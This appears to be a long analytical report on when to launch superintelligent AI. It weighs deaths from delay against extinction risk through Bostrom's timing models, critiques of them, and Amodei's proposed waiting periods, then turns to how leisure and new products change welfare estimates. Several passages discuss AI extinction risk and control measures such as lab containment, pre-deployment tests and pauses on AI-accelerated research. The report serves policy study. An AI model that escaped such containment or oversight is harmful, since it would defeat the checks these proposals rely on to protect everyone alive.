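Jones's planner counts everyone who will ever live, whereas Bostrom's models count only people now alive. Bostrom weighs the danger of launching too late against the danger of a failed launch. If AI could stop ageing, anyone who died the year before its launch would miss centuries of life. If the launch failed, everyone alive would lose the decades they could otherwise expect. The models measure the length and quality of life in quality-adjusted life years, so consumption matters only if it makes a year of life better.

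### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, a person alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. A successful launch would bring treatments that keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

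(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

If the quality of life can change too, this becomes the earlier rule, with m for the yearly death rate and q for the quality of a year, each marked 0 without AI and 1 after a successful launch:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If AI only adds 20 years to the 40, the risk threshold is 33%, compared with the earlier 67% if it also makes life twice as good.

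Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery and rejects the more common comparison to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette would be safe if they put the gun down, whereas everyone now alive will eventually die if medicine stays as it is. About 170,000 people die every day. But a patient who expected surgeons to improve could wait, and would be foolish to accept a 97% risk today if a much safer operation were a few years away.

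### How long to wait for safer AI

If safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch by 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, a rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life.

If launching now carries a 20% risk of death, waiting a year raises a person's chance of surviving the launch by 2 percentage points. But they also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch they had an 80% chance of surviving. This lowers their overall chance by 2 points, so they should be close to indifferent. At a 50% risk, waiting adds 5 points and subtracts 1.25, so they should wait. At 5%, it adds half a point and subtracts 2.4, so they should launch at once.

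More exactly, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (10.5% for a fall of 10% a year). We can call p* the launch level. Here it is 18.6%, far below the 97% threshold, because it compares launching now with launching later, while the threshold compares launching now with never launching.

The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times.

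| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4. A reader on the LessWrong forum who rebuilt the model spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

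The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough, but if it hardly falls at all, too many people die while waiting for a small improvement. When the risk falls by 1% a year, launching is optimal in the model once the risk is at or below 69%, so it is optimal to launch immediately even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

Some forum readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it more or less was. But the choice of figure makes little difference to the waiting times. With lifespans of a billion years, the launch level for 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2% (computed here), because once life after launch is very long, only the chance of reaching it matters.

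The death rate before launch matters much more, and the model's constant 2.5% a year is seriously flawed. It gives roughly the right average lifespan, but far too many deaths in the early years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's 8 billion. With a rate of 0.8%, the launch level falls to 6.4%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to 11 years. If the rate rose to 1% by launch as the people now alive aged, the wait would be about nine years (all computed here). The case for hurrying is therefore much weaker than the table suggests.

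### Impatience, better lives and extra years

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. These are the results when the risk falls by 10% a year:

| What the model counts | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
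| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

**Discounting** delays the launch because most of the extra years are far in the future. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44% (computed here).

**Better quality of life** brings the launch forward, because each year of waiting replaces a better year with an ordinary one. It can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a starting risk of 50% and no improvement in quality, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

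Consumption enters the model through quality. In Jones's function with γ = 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year of life at most 17% better. The next table assumes an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year and a discount rate of 3%. The waits of 11.3, 6.7 and 4.1 years are Bostrom's, and the rest of the table is computed here from the same formulas.

| What a successful launch brings | Launch level | Wait |
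|---|---|---|
| Unlimited consumption, but no longer life | 5% | 22 years |
| 1,400 years of life at today's quality | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 1,400 years and unlimited consumption | 18% | 9.8 years |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 1,400 years, each ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| 1,400 years, each infinitely good | 34% | 3.6 years |

A planner who counted only consumption would wait 22 years before launching AI. Counting longer life cuts the wait to about 11 years, and adding unlimited consumption shortens it by only another year and a half. Longer life also raised Jones's risk threshold far more than growth did.

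The effect of quality levels off at the bottom of the table. If life after launch were infinitely good, the planner would care only about reaching it. Each year of delay reduces the value of the launch by 5.5%, of which 2.5 points come from deaths and 3 from impatience. At a risk of 34%, a year of safety progress raises the chance of a successful launch by the same 5.5%. Above that risk, the gain from waiting exceeds the loss, however good life after launch would be.

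These waits depend less on the death rate than the undiscounted ones do, because impatience now accounts for more than half of the loss from delay. A death rate of 0.8% would still lengthen the 6.7-year wait to about 11 years (computed here).

**Diminishing value of extra years** makes the planner more cautious. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, though a person who valued all years equally would be indifferent. Bostrom therefore raises a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, which corresponds to a curvature of 0.26, a typical value in studies of how people trade length of life against other things. Someone with these preferences would take the coin toss only if winning multiplied that total by at least 2.55 (computed here). This curvature applies to a person's whole life, so it can't be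 compared directly with γ, which applies to a single year's consumption.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

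In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk, and the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left (computed here). With 3% discounting, life twice as good and a curvature of 0.26, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when the risk starts to fall more slowly.

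Suppose that such a system is normally five years away, that the starting risk is 20%, and that safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. If the planner can't change the arrival date, the best pause after the system arrives is about nine months. If the planner can also choose how fast to build it, the best plan is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. People then get its benefits about four and a half years sooner, at a risk of about 10% instead of 9% (this report calculates the risks). Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then taking time before deploying it widely.

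This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one but no measurements of its size, and without it an early launch would carry nearly all of the starting risk. The plan also assumes that a company could keep a superintelligent system in its laboratory for more than a year without the system causing a disaster from there, and without thieves or rivals obtaining the same capability.

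A fixed pause is a crude plan if tests can reveal how dangerous the system is. Bostrom's next model starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk fails 19 times out of 20. A single test barely distinguishes a 20% risk from a 10% risk, because the system passes 80% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

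Tests can make the launch earlier or later. In the scenario above, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the five-year phase is 10% a year instead of 5%, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected welfare is higher in both cases because the planner launches sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly. Tests have no value if the people in charge launch regardless of the results.

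Better medicine would also justify a longer wait. Suppose we knew that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. People would then face about the same risk of death over a fifty-year wait as they now face in less than ten years. In the forum discussion, one reader complained that Bostrom modelled such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it was. Bostrom replied that progress had been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up even before superintelligence, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

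### Who would want to go first?

The best launch date depends on a person's risk of dying. Bostrom's first timing formula, with 10% yearly progress, gives the launch risk below which each person should want to launch (computed here). For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, roughly the risk in the mid-eighties, that level is 48%. At a 1% chance, roughly the risk at 60, it is 8%. For a healthy 20-year-old it is zero, since their death rate is already as low as it would be after the launch. If they care only about how long they live, they lose nothing by waiting until they begin to age.

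People who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In the table above, the planner waits 11.3 years if the launch leaves the quality of life unchanged and 4.1 years if it makes life ten times as good. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left in which to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, because their shorter life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

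All this assumes that the old and the poor would get the treatments. A forum reader pointed out that superintelligence might lengthen the lives of a few thousand billionaires and nobody else. Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone benefits equally, and the paper sets aside most questions about who would gain from AI. Someone who did not expect to get the treatments would have no reason to take the risk.

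Bostrom also considers a prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. On most versions of this view, the best launch date is earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor get more weight and want AI launched sooner. The result could change if having lived a long time counts as good fortune, because the planner would then give priority to the young.

Bostrom rejects that way of counting with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because they have lived fewer years so far.

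The launch should be significantly later on the view that a life is complete at around 70, so that dying younger is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The young would then have a great deal to lose from a failed launch, and the old would gain little from a successful one except better health and comfort. Bostrom replies that people may hold this view only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but little evidence of how much someone would value living past 800.

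People also care about one another. A grandmother might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Bostrom's model gives no extra weight to the fact that a failed launch would leave nobody alive, whereas other people live on when a patient dies in surgery. Much of the criticism of the model concerns this difference.

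The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper counts only people now alive, and counts their well-being while largely ignoring what they want. He does not think the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Similarly, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wrote on the forum that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand.

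Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and responded to each. Concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for parents favours an earlier one. AI might make the world easier to understand, since most people can't explain the technology they use now. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate, future analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction.

The last answer is the weakest, because hardly anybody hopes that humanity will end, so counting what living people want for the future can only delay the launch. Even a weak concern for future generations makes a large difference. The forum reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Remaining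 life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to about 6% (the risks are computed here). If people were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's first table.

Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, went further and compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who will kill others to avoid dying. Habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Habryka added that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive had a happy life.

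Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible morality, and that working out what each part implies is normal in philosophy. Bostrom added that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that governments give future people less weight, but pointed out that this is very different from giving them none. Habryka is right about this, and the 10% test shows how much the difference matters. Bostrom's results help show what people would risk for their own survival, but they are not a good guide to what a government should risk.

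The reader who ran the 10% test also objected to the 97% figure. According to one of the paper's footnotes, the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the same rule would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people by lottery might also be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that it would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives.

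That is a fair answer about the 97%, but the reader's argument also applies to smaller risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the undiscounted model is when it has fallen to 32%. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live much longer. Anyone who cares about future generations should think a 32% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have descendants.

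Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Häggström calls the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions the paper makes attractive. Kulveit raised both worries on the forum. On consent, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can study a choice without settling who should make it. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications.

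### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has also tried to weigh lives lost to delay against the dangers of haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that their father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but still calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposes legislation to this end. One proposal would have companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from speeding up the development of their successors beyond anyone's control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

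The delay would be fairly short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the proposal's effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

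Four months is close to the shortest pause in Bostrom's scenario above, which his planner would choose at a starting risk of 5%. At a risk of 20% or 50%, the planner would pause about four times as long. How much a four-month pause would reduce the risk depends on how fast safety improves. During the burst of progress that Bostrom hopes for, it would cut a 20% risk to about 14%. With ordinary progress of 10% a year, it would cut the risk only to 19.3%.

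Even the smaller reduction would be worth the delay for people now alive. About 21 million people die in 126 days, but lowering the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points would save, on average, more than 50 million of the 8 billion people alive (all computed here).

Bostrom would hurry until the dangerous system exists and then pause once, while Amodei's rule would slow the approach to it with a short wait after each new model. Repeated waits might give researchers several smaller bursts of progress, since they could study each system before it helped to build the next. They would also add some caution before anyone knew which model would turn out to be the dangerous one.

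Critics think the waits are much too short. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI is improving itself. Even if each 14-day wait stopped all progress, six would total only 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about the length of Bostrom's 1.3-year pause. But that total assumes that all progress stops during each wait, and in Gould and Bostock's model most of it continues.

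In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

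Bostrom also worries that a pause could push research into secret or military projects, or let faster computers accumulate so that progress is explosive when it resumes. An international ban, he fears, might become permanent. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading company pauses while its rivals catch up, but no company's lead is longer than a few months.

Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk must fall before launch. In Bostrom's scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the planner launches when AI still has about a 10% chance of killing everyone. If ordinary progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, getting from 20% to 1% would take 28 years, during which at least a fifth of the people now alive would die (computed here). Someone who counts only people now alive should launch well before the risk reaches 1%, but someone who also cares about later generations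 could reasonably decide to wait.

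## What changes when leisure and time are counted?

So far, a year of life has counted the same whether people spend it on work or leisure. Counting leisure makes deployment look better, because AI could take over people's work and give them more free time. But people also need time to enjoy what they own, so a 24-hour day may limit how much they benefit from extra consumption.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that "as we get richer, we naturally work less" and calls this a good thing. The welfare function in *The A.I. Dilemma* does not count extra leisure as a benefit of AI, and few other models of AI and growth do. The planner in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might spread through the economy, counts only consumption. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, project GDP, wages, job changes and unemployment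 up to 2030, but not free time.

Some papers do count leisure or free time. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), working hours reduce utility, and *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) proposes an automation index that counts time freed from work as a benefit. Both are about jobs, though, and neither addresses how much extinction risk the extra leisure would justify.

### Why people still work so much

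People who can choose their hours stop working when the pay for one more hour is worth no more to them than an hour of free time. A higher wage gives them a reason to work longer, because each hour of work buys more (the substitution effect), but also a reason to stop earlier, because they are richer and need the extra money less (the income effect).

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected the income effect to far outweigh the substitution effect. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He thought growth would soon satisfy people's absolute needs, meaning those they feel whatever their neighbours have.

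The forecast of living standards was good. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year, so it is now nearly seven times its 1930 level (computed here). But a full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week.

Working hours have fallen, but much more slowly than Keynes expected. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average worker worldwide worked about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 and 2,100 in 2025. Output per hour rose 24-fold over the same period, so hours fell by about 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) finds that hours fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over time. The postwar United States is an exception, with no trend in hours.

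American hours seemed to favour combining leisure with consumption in the utility function. The longer record fits separable leisure better. Boppart and Krusell work out which utility functions can produce a steady fall in hours, and all of them have an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. One function that qualifies, if γ is above 1, is Jones's utility of consumption minus a cost of work,

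χH^(1+1/φ)/(1 + 1/φ),

where H is hours worked, χ sets how unpleasant work is, and φ sets how steeply the cost of another hour rises. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* uses φ = 0.5, which makes the total cost of work proportional to the cube of hours. If people live on their wages, a 1% rise in wages then lowers hours by

(γ − 1)/(γ + 2) percent.

This is zero with log utility, 0.14% with γ = 1.5, 0.25% with γ = 2 and 0.4% with γ = 3. The estimate of 0.15% from Andreescu and colleagues implies a γ of about 1.5. If productivity grows by 2% a year, Boppart and Krusell's figure implies a γ between 1.75 and 2 (all computed here). Working hours are thus a reason to doubt log utility and the very high extinction risks it implies are acceptable, and this evidence doesn't depend on people's attitudes to risk.

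That reason isn't very strong, because people don't set their working hours alone. Most of the fall in hours came between 1860 and 1980, as trade unions and labour parties grew, and Andreescu and colleagues call their elasticity of 0.15 "political". Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, find that income explains little of the difference in hours between countries, while rules on working time, schooling and pensions explain much more. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average almost the same today, though men now do less of it and women more.

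Paid hours are also a poor measure of leisure because they leave out housework. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst used five decades of American time-use surveys to show that leisure had grown even though average paid hours had hardly changed. Men were doing less paid work and women less housework.

If hours kept responding to productivity as they have since 1800, a 50-fold rise in productivity would shorten a 40-hour week to about 22 hours. Reaching Keynes's 15 hours would take a rise of about 700-fold. These estimates, computed here, assume that wages rise with productivity, which might not hold with AI. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation could either raise or lower wages. If wages fell while people received a large income from machines, both the lower wages and the extra income would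 favour working less.

### The value of never having to work

If AI did all paid work and people's incomes didn't fall, we could value the freed hours at the after-tax wage, since that is what people now give up when they take an extra hour off.

- In Jones and Klenow's data, Americans worked 889 hours per person in 2006, counting children and retired people.
- When US consumption was about $40,000 per person, the average wage was roughly $27 an hour. A marginal tax rate of a third would leave $18.
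- 889 hours at $18 an hour comes to $16,000, or 40% of consumption.

That is a gain of 0.4 on the Δ scale, which measures changes in other goods in years of today's consumption. This figure is too high because it values every freed hour at the wage, which is the value of only the first. Later hours are worth less, since someone who already has every afternoon off gets less from a free morning.

The size of the overestimate depends on how fast free time loses value as people get more of it. If the disutility of work rises with the cube of hours worked, the freed hours together are worth a third of what they would earn at the wage, and Δ is 0.13. This is probably too low, because it implies that the first few minutes of work each week are no burden, even to someone who hates the job. The other estimate in the table assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of free time. An American worker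 in Jones and Klenow's data works 1,836 hours a year out of about 5,840 waking hours. With these figures, the freed hours are worth 82% of what they would earn at the wage, and Δ is 0.33.

The table uses Jones's calibration and assumes that all paid work ends on the day of deployment. The last three rows are computed here.

| Value of the freed hours | Δ | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | Infinite consumption, γ = 3 |
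|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Cubic cost of work | 0.13 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Logarithmic free time | 0.33 | 9.3% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Every hour at the full wage | 0.40 | 10.1% | 12.2% | 8.2% |

Ending all paid work could nearly double the risk threshold for 10% growth, but even the most generous estimate is far below the 29% that Jones gets from halving mortality. Work takes only about 15% of the average American's waking hours, counting people without jobs. Ending it would free about 12 years' worth of waking time over an 80-year life (computed here), whereas halving mortality adds a hundred years of life in Jones's model.

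Robots that did the housework would free more time. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that people worldwide spend roughly as many hours on domestic work as on paid work. If we treat both kinds of work alike, the cubic estimate doubles to 0.27, and the threshold for infinite consumption at γ = 2 rises from 8.9% to 10.6% (computed here). Some domestic work is looking after one's own children, though, and many parents wouldn't want a robot to do all of that childcare.

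Working hours would probably fall even without AI. If they fell by 0.4% a year, the risk justified by 10% growth would be 6.0% rather than 6.7% under the cubic estimate (computed here).

A little of this leisure may have arrived already. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the efficiency gain from generative AI lets users spend 1.3 percentage points more of their time at work on leisure, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Productivity figures miss this benefit because these workers finish the same tasks with less effort instead of producing more.

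### A three-day week or 40% unemployment

The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that a three-day week and 40% unemployment involve the same amount of work. He thinks whether the result is a catastrophe or a wonderland depends on how society shares the gains, according to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026).

How working hours are shared matters too, even if everyone has the same income. With the cubic cost, cutting everybody's hours by 40% reduces the total burden of work by 78%, because each person's last hours are the most tiring. If 40% of workers lose their jobs and the rest keep the same hours, the burden falls by only 40% (both figures computed here). Keynes also wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible, but his reason was that most people would need a little work to be content.

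In practice, unemployed people also lose income. An average worker's freed hours are worth about $11,000 a year by the cubic estimate. For someone with average consumption and γ = 2, a 22% drop in consumption would cancel that benefit (computed here).

The wage also overstates the value of free time that people didn't choose. Someone who moves to a three-day week to get two more days off values those days at least as much as the lost pay. But an unemployed person looking for work at the going wage would rather have the pay than the free hours, so those hours are worth less to them than the wage, even before counting anything else they lost with the job.

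A planner can take such differences between people into account. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, a utilitarian planner phases out work as machines improve, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. A planner who used only the average Δ would miss these differences and might accept an extinction risk for leisure that goes mostly to people who don't want it.

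### Enjoyment takes time

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker argued that households combine goods with their own time to produce the things they ultimately want. Seeing a play, for example, takes actors, a building and the playgoer's time. The full price includes the value of that time. A $30 ticket and three hours valued at a wage of $18 an hour come to $84, of which time is 64%. If the wage triples and the ticket price stays the same, time's share rises to 84%.

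In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder argued that people get richer but their days don't get longer, so they try to use more goods in each hour, and they also have to look after everything they have bought. In his view, they hurry from one expensive pastime to the next and neglect pleasures that more goods can't improve, such as sitting and thinking.

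A small model, built for this report, shows how a fixed day can limit the benefits of consumption. Let C be consumption and L be free hours, both set at 1 today. Enjoyment is

Z = 1/(a/C + (1 − a)/L),

where a is the share of goods in the combined value of goods and free time. The average American has about 4,950 free waking hours a year, worth $89,000 at $18 an hour, alongside $40,000 of consumption. So a is about 0.31. The formula gives goods and time an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that people can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

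If flow utility is 6 + (log Z)/a, a year of life is still worth six years of consumption today, and utility rises without limit as enjoyment does. But consumption alone can't raise enjoyment without limit. If L stays at 1 and consumption becomes infinite, Z rises only to 1/0.69, or 1.45, which gives flow utility a ceiling of 7.2, close to the 7 in Jones's formula with γ = 2.

The next table compares this with an elasticity of 1, for which utility is the log of consumption plus a separate term for leisure. Ordinary growth and the effective discount rate are both 2%, as in Jones's model. The thresholds are this report's own calculations.

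| What AI brings | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 36% | 6% |
| 10% growth and no paid work | 38% | 12% |
| 10% growth and halved mortality | 59% | 30% |
| Infinite consumption | Any risk short of certainty | 9% |

When time is scarce, a planner with log utility loses most of the reason to take risks for the sake of growth. Someone with only 16 waking hours a day can get only limited benefits, even from unlimited goods. This is true even though extra enjoyment loses value no faster in this model than under log utility.

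Free time, by contrast, gains value as people get richer. Ending paid work adds about six percentage points to the threshold when the elasticity is 0.5, but only two when it is 1. The freed hours are worth 0.36 to people with today's consumption and 0.53 to people with unlimited goods.

Extra years of life gain value for the same reason. A day has a fixed number of hours, so the only way to get more time is to live longer. For someone ten times as rich as the average American, a year of life is worth 51 years of consumption at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with about 8 in Jones's log formula (computed here).

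These results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.8, infinite consumption would justify a risk of 37% rather than 9% (computed here). Nobody has ever had unlimited goods, and very rich people today are a poor guide because they can buy other people's time by hiring cooks, drivers and assistants. Not everyone could have that help unless machines provided it.

### Can new products raise the ceiling?

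The economist Philip Trammell thinks the usual picture of a utility ceiling is misleading. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society called the Golden Horde whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. A middle-class American today is probably better off than a member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. New products have raised the ceiling, and that gain can't be expressed as a larger quantity of horses, even an infinite one.

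In Trammell's formula, people get a limited amount of utility from each kind of good, and total utility is the sum over all kinds. If N is the range of products, with today's range set at 1, then for γ = 2 we can write it as

u = 7N − N²/c.

With N = 1, this is Jones's formula. The ceiling is 7N, so doubling the number of kinds of goods would double the ceiling. If AI brought infinite consumption and a range of products 10% wider than today's, the risk threshold would be 16% instead of 7.1%. With twice today's range, it would be 54%. The 16% and 54% figures are this report's own calculations.

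Those figures assume that nobody would invent anything new without AI. Trammell suggests estimating how fast the range of products grows by comparing how people treat risk with how they save. People seem to dislike risk more than they dislike having less now and more later, although standard models use the same curvature for both. New products could explain the gap, because they give people a reason to save for a future when they will already be richer. If behaviour towards risk implies a curvature of 2 and saving implies a curvature of 1, the range must be growing half as fast as consumption, or about 1% a year.

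If the range grew by 1% a year with or without AI, infinite consumption would again justify a risk of 7.1%. If AI raised that rate to 1.2%, it would justify a risk of 26% (both computed here). Trammell's argument could therefore greatly raise the acceptable risk, but only to the extent that AI speeds up invention. The result is also extremely sensitive to the range's growth rate, which nobody measures.

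New products also help explain why Keynes was wrong about working hours. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that standard models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to prefer other goods to consumption. A worker in 1930 who imagined having eight times as much of everything then on sale might well have planned to take most of the week off. That worker's grandchildren could also buy flights and computers, so they had more reason to keep earning.

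This formula is poorly suited to a distant future because it ignores the time people need to use products. In the formula, each new product adds to utility without taking time from the others, but someone with twice as many things to do has half as long for each. A product can avoid this limit in two ways.

AI can save time, as a washing machine does. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models households that divide their time online between leisure and chores such as paying bills, and ChatGPT can speed up the chores. The time AI can free for leisure is limited, because even a household with no chores left has only its waking hours.

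Technology can also make each hour better, with no obvious limit, as recorded music did for people who couldn't go to concerts. If AI made every free hour count for two in the small model above, the threshold for infinite consumption would rise from 9% to 30% (computed here), almost as high as if AI had halved mortality instead. But few past inventions can have doubled the value of all of a person's free time. People also spend some of their best hours with each other, and new products may not improve those hours much.

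The growth rate might not reflect any of this. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) gives an example in which people have only food, and food production grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. People are better off, yet measured growth falls towards 1% as they spend more on music. An AI that led to thousands of new kinds of goods could therefore benefit people more than one that raised growth to 10% by producing more of the same goods.

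New products would also make richer people less willing to give up consumption for safety. With γ = 2 and today's range of products, someone ten times as rich as the average American would value a year of life at 69 years of consumption. With twice the range, the figure would be 34 (computed here), because there would be more left to buy. Trammell notes the awkward result that people who care most about the distant future might want to slow the arrival of new products for a while, even though those products bring most of the long-run gains in welfare.

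## What if AI takes away work, purpose or relationships?

The estimates of free time counted only the hours a job takes, so they treated the end of paid work as a benefit. But people who lose their jobs can also lose their colleagues, their routine and their standing with their families. With γ = 2, a permanent loss worth half a year's consumption per year would cancel the whole gain from infinite consumption. That loss is only a twelfth of today's flow utility, so AI could make everyone rich and still leave them worse off, even if the harm to the rest of their lives were fairly small.

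### What money does and doesn't bring

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson asks whether the higher incomes AI might bring would make people happier, and where people would find meaning without work.

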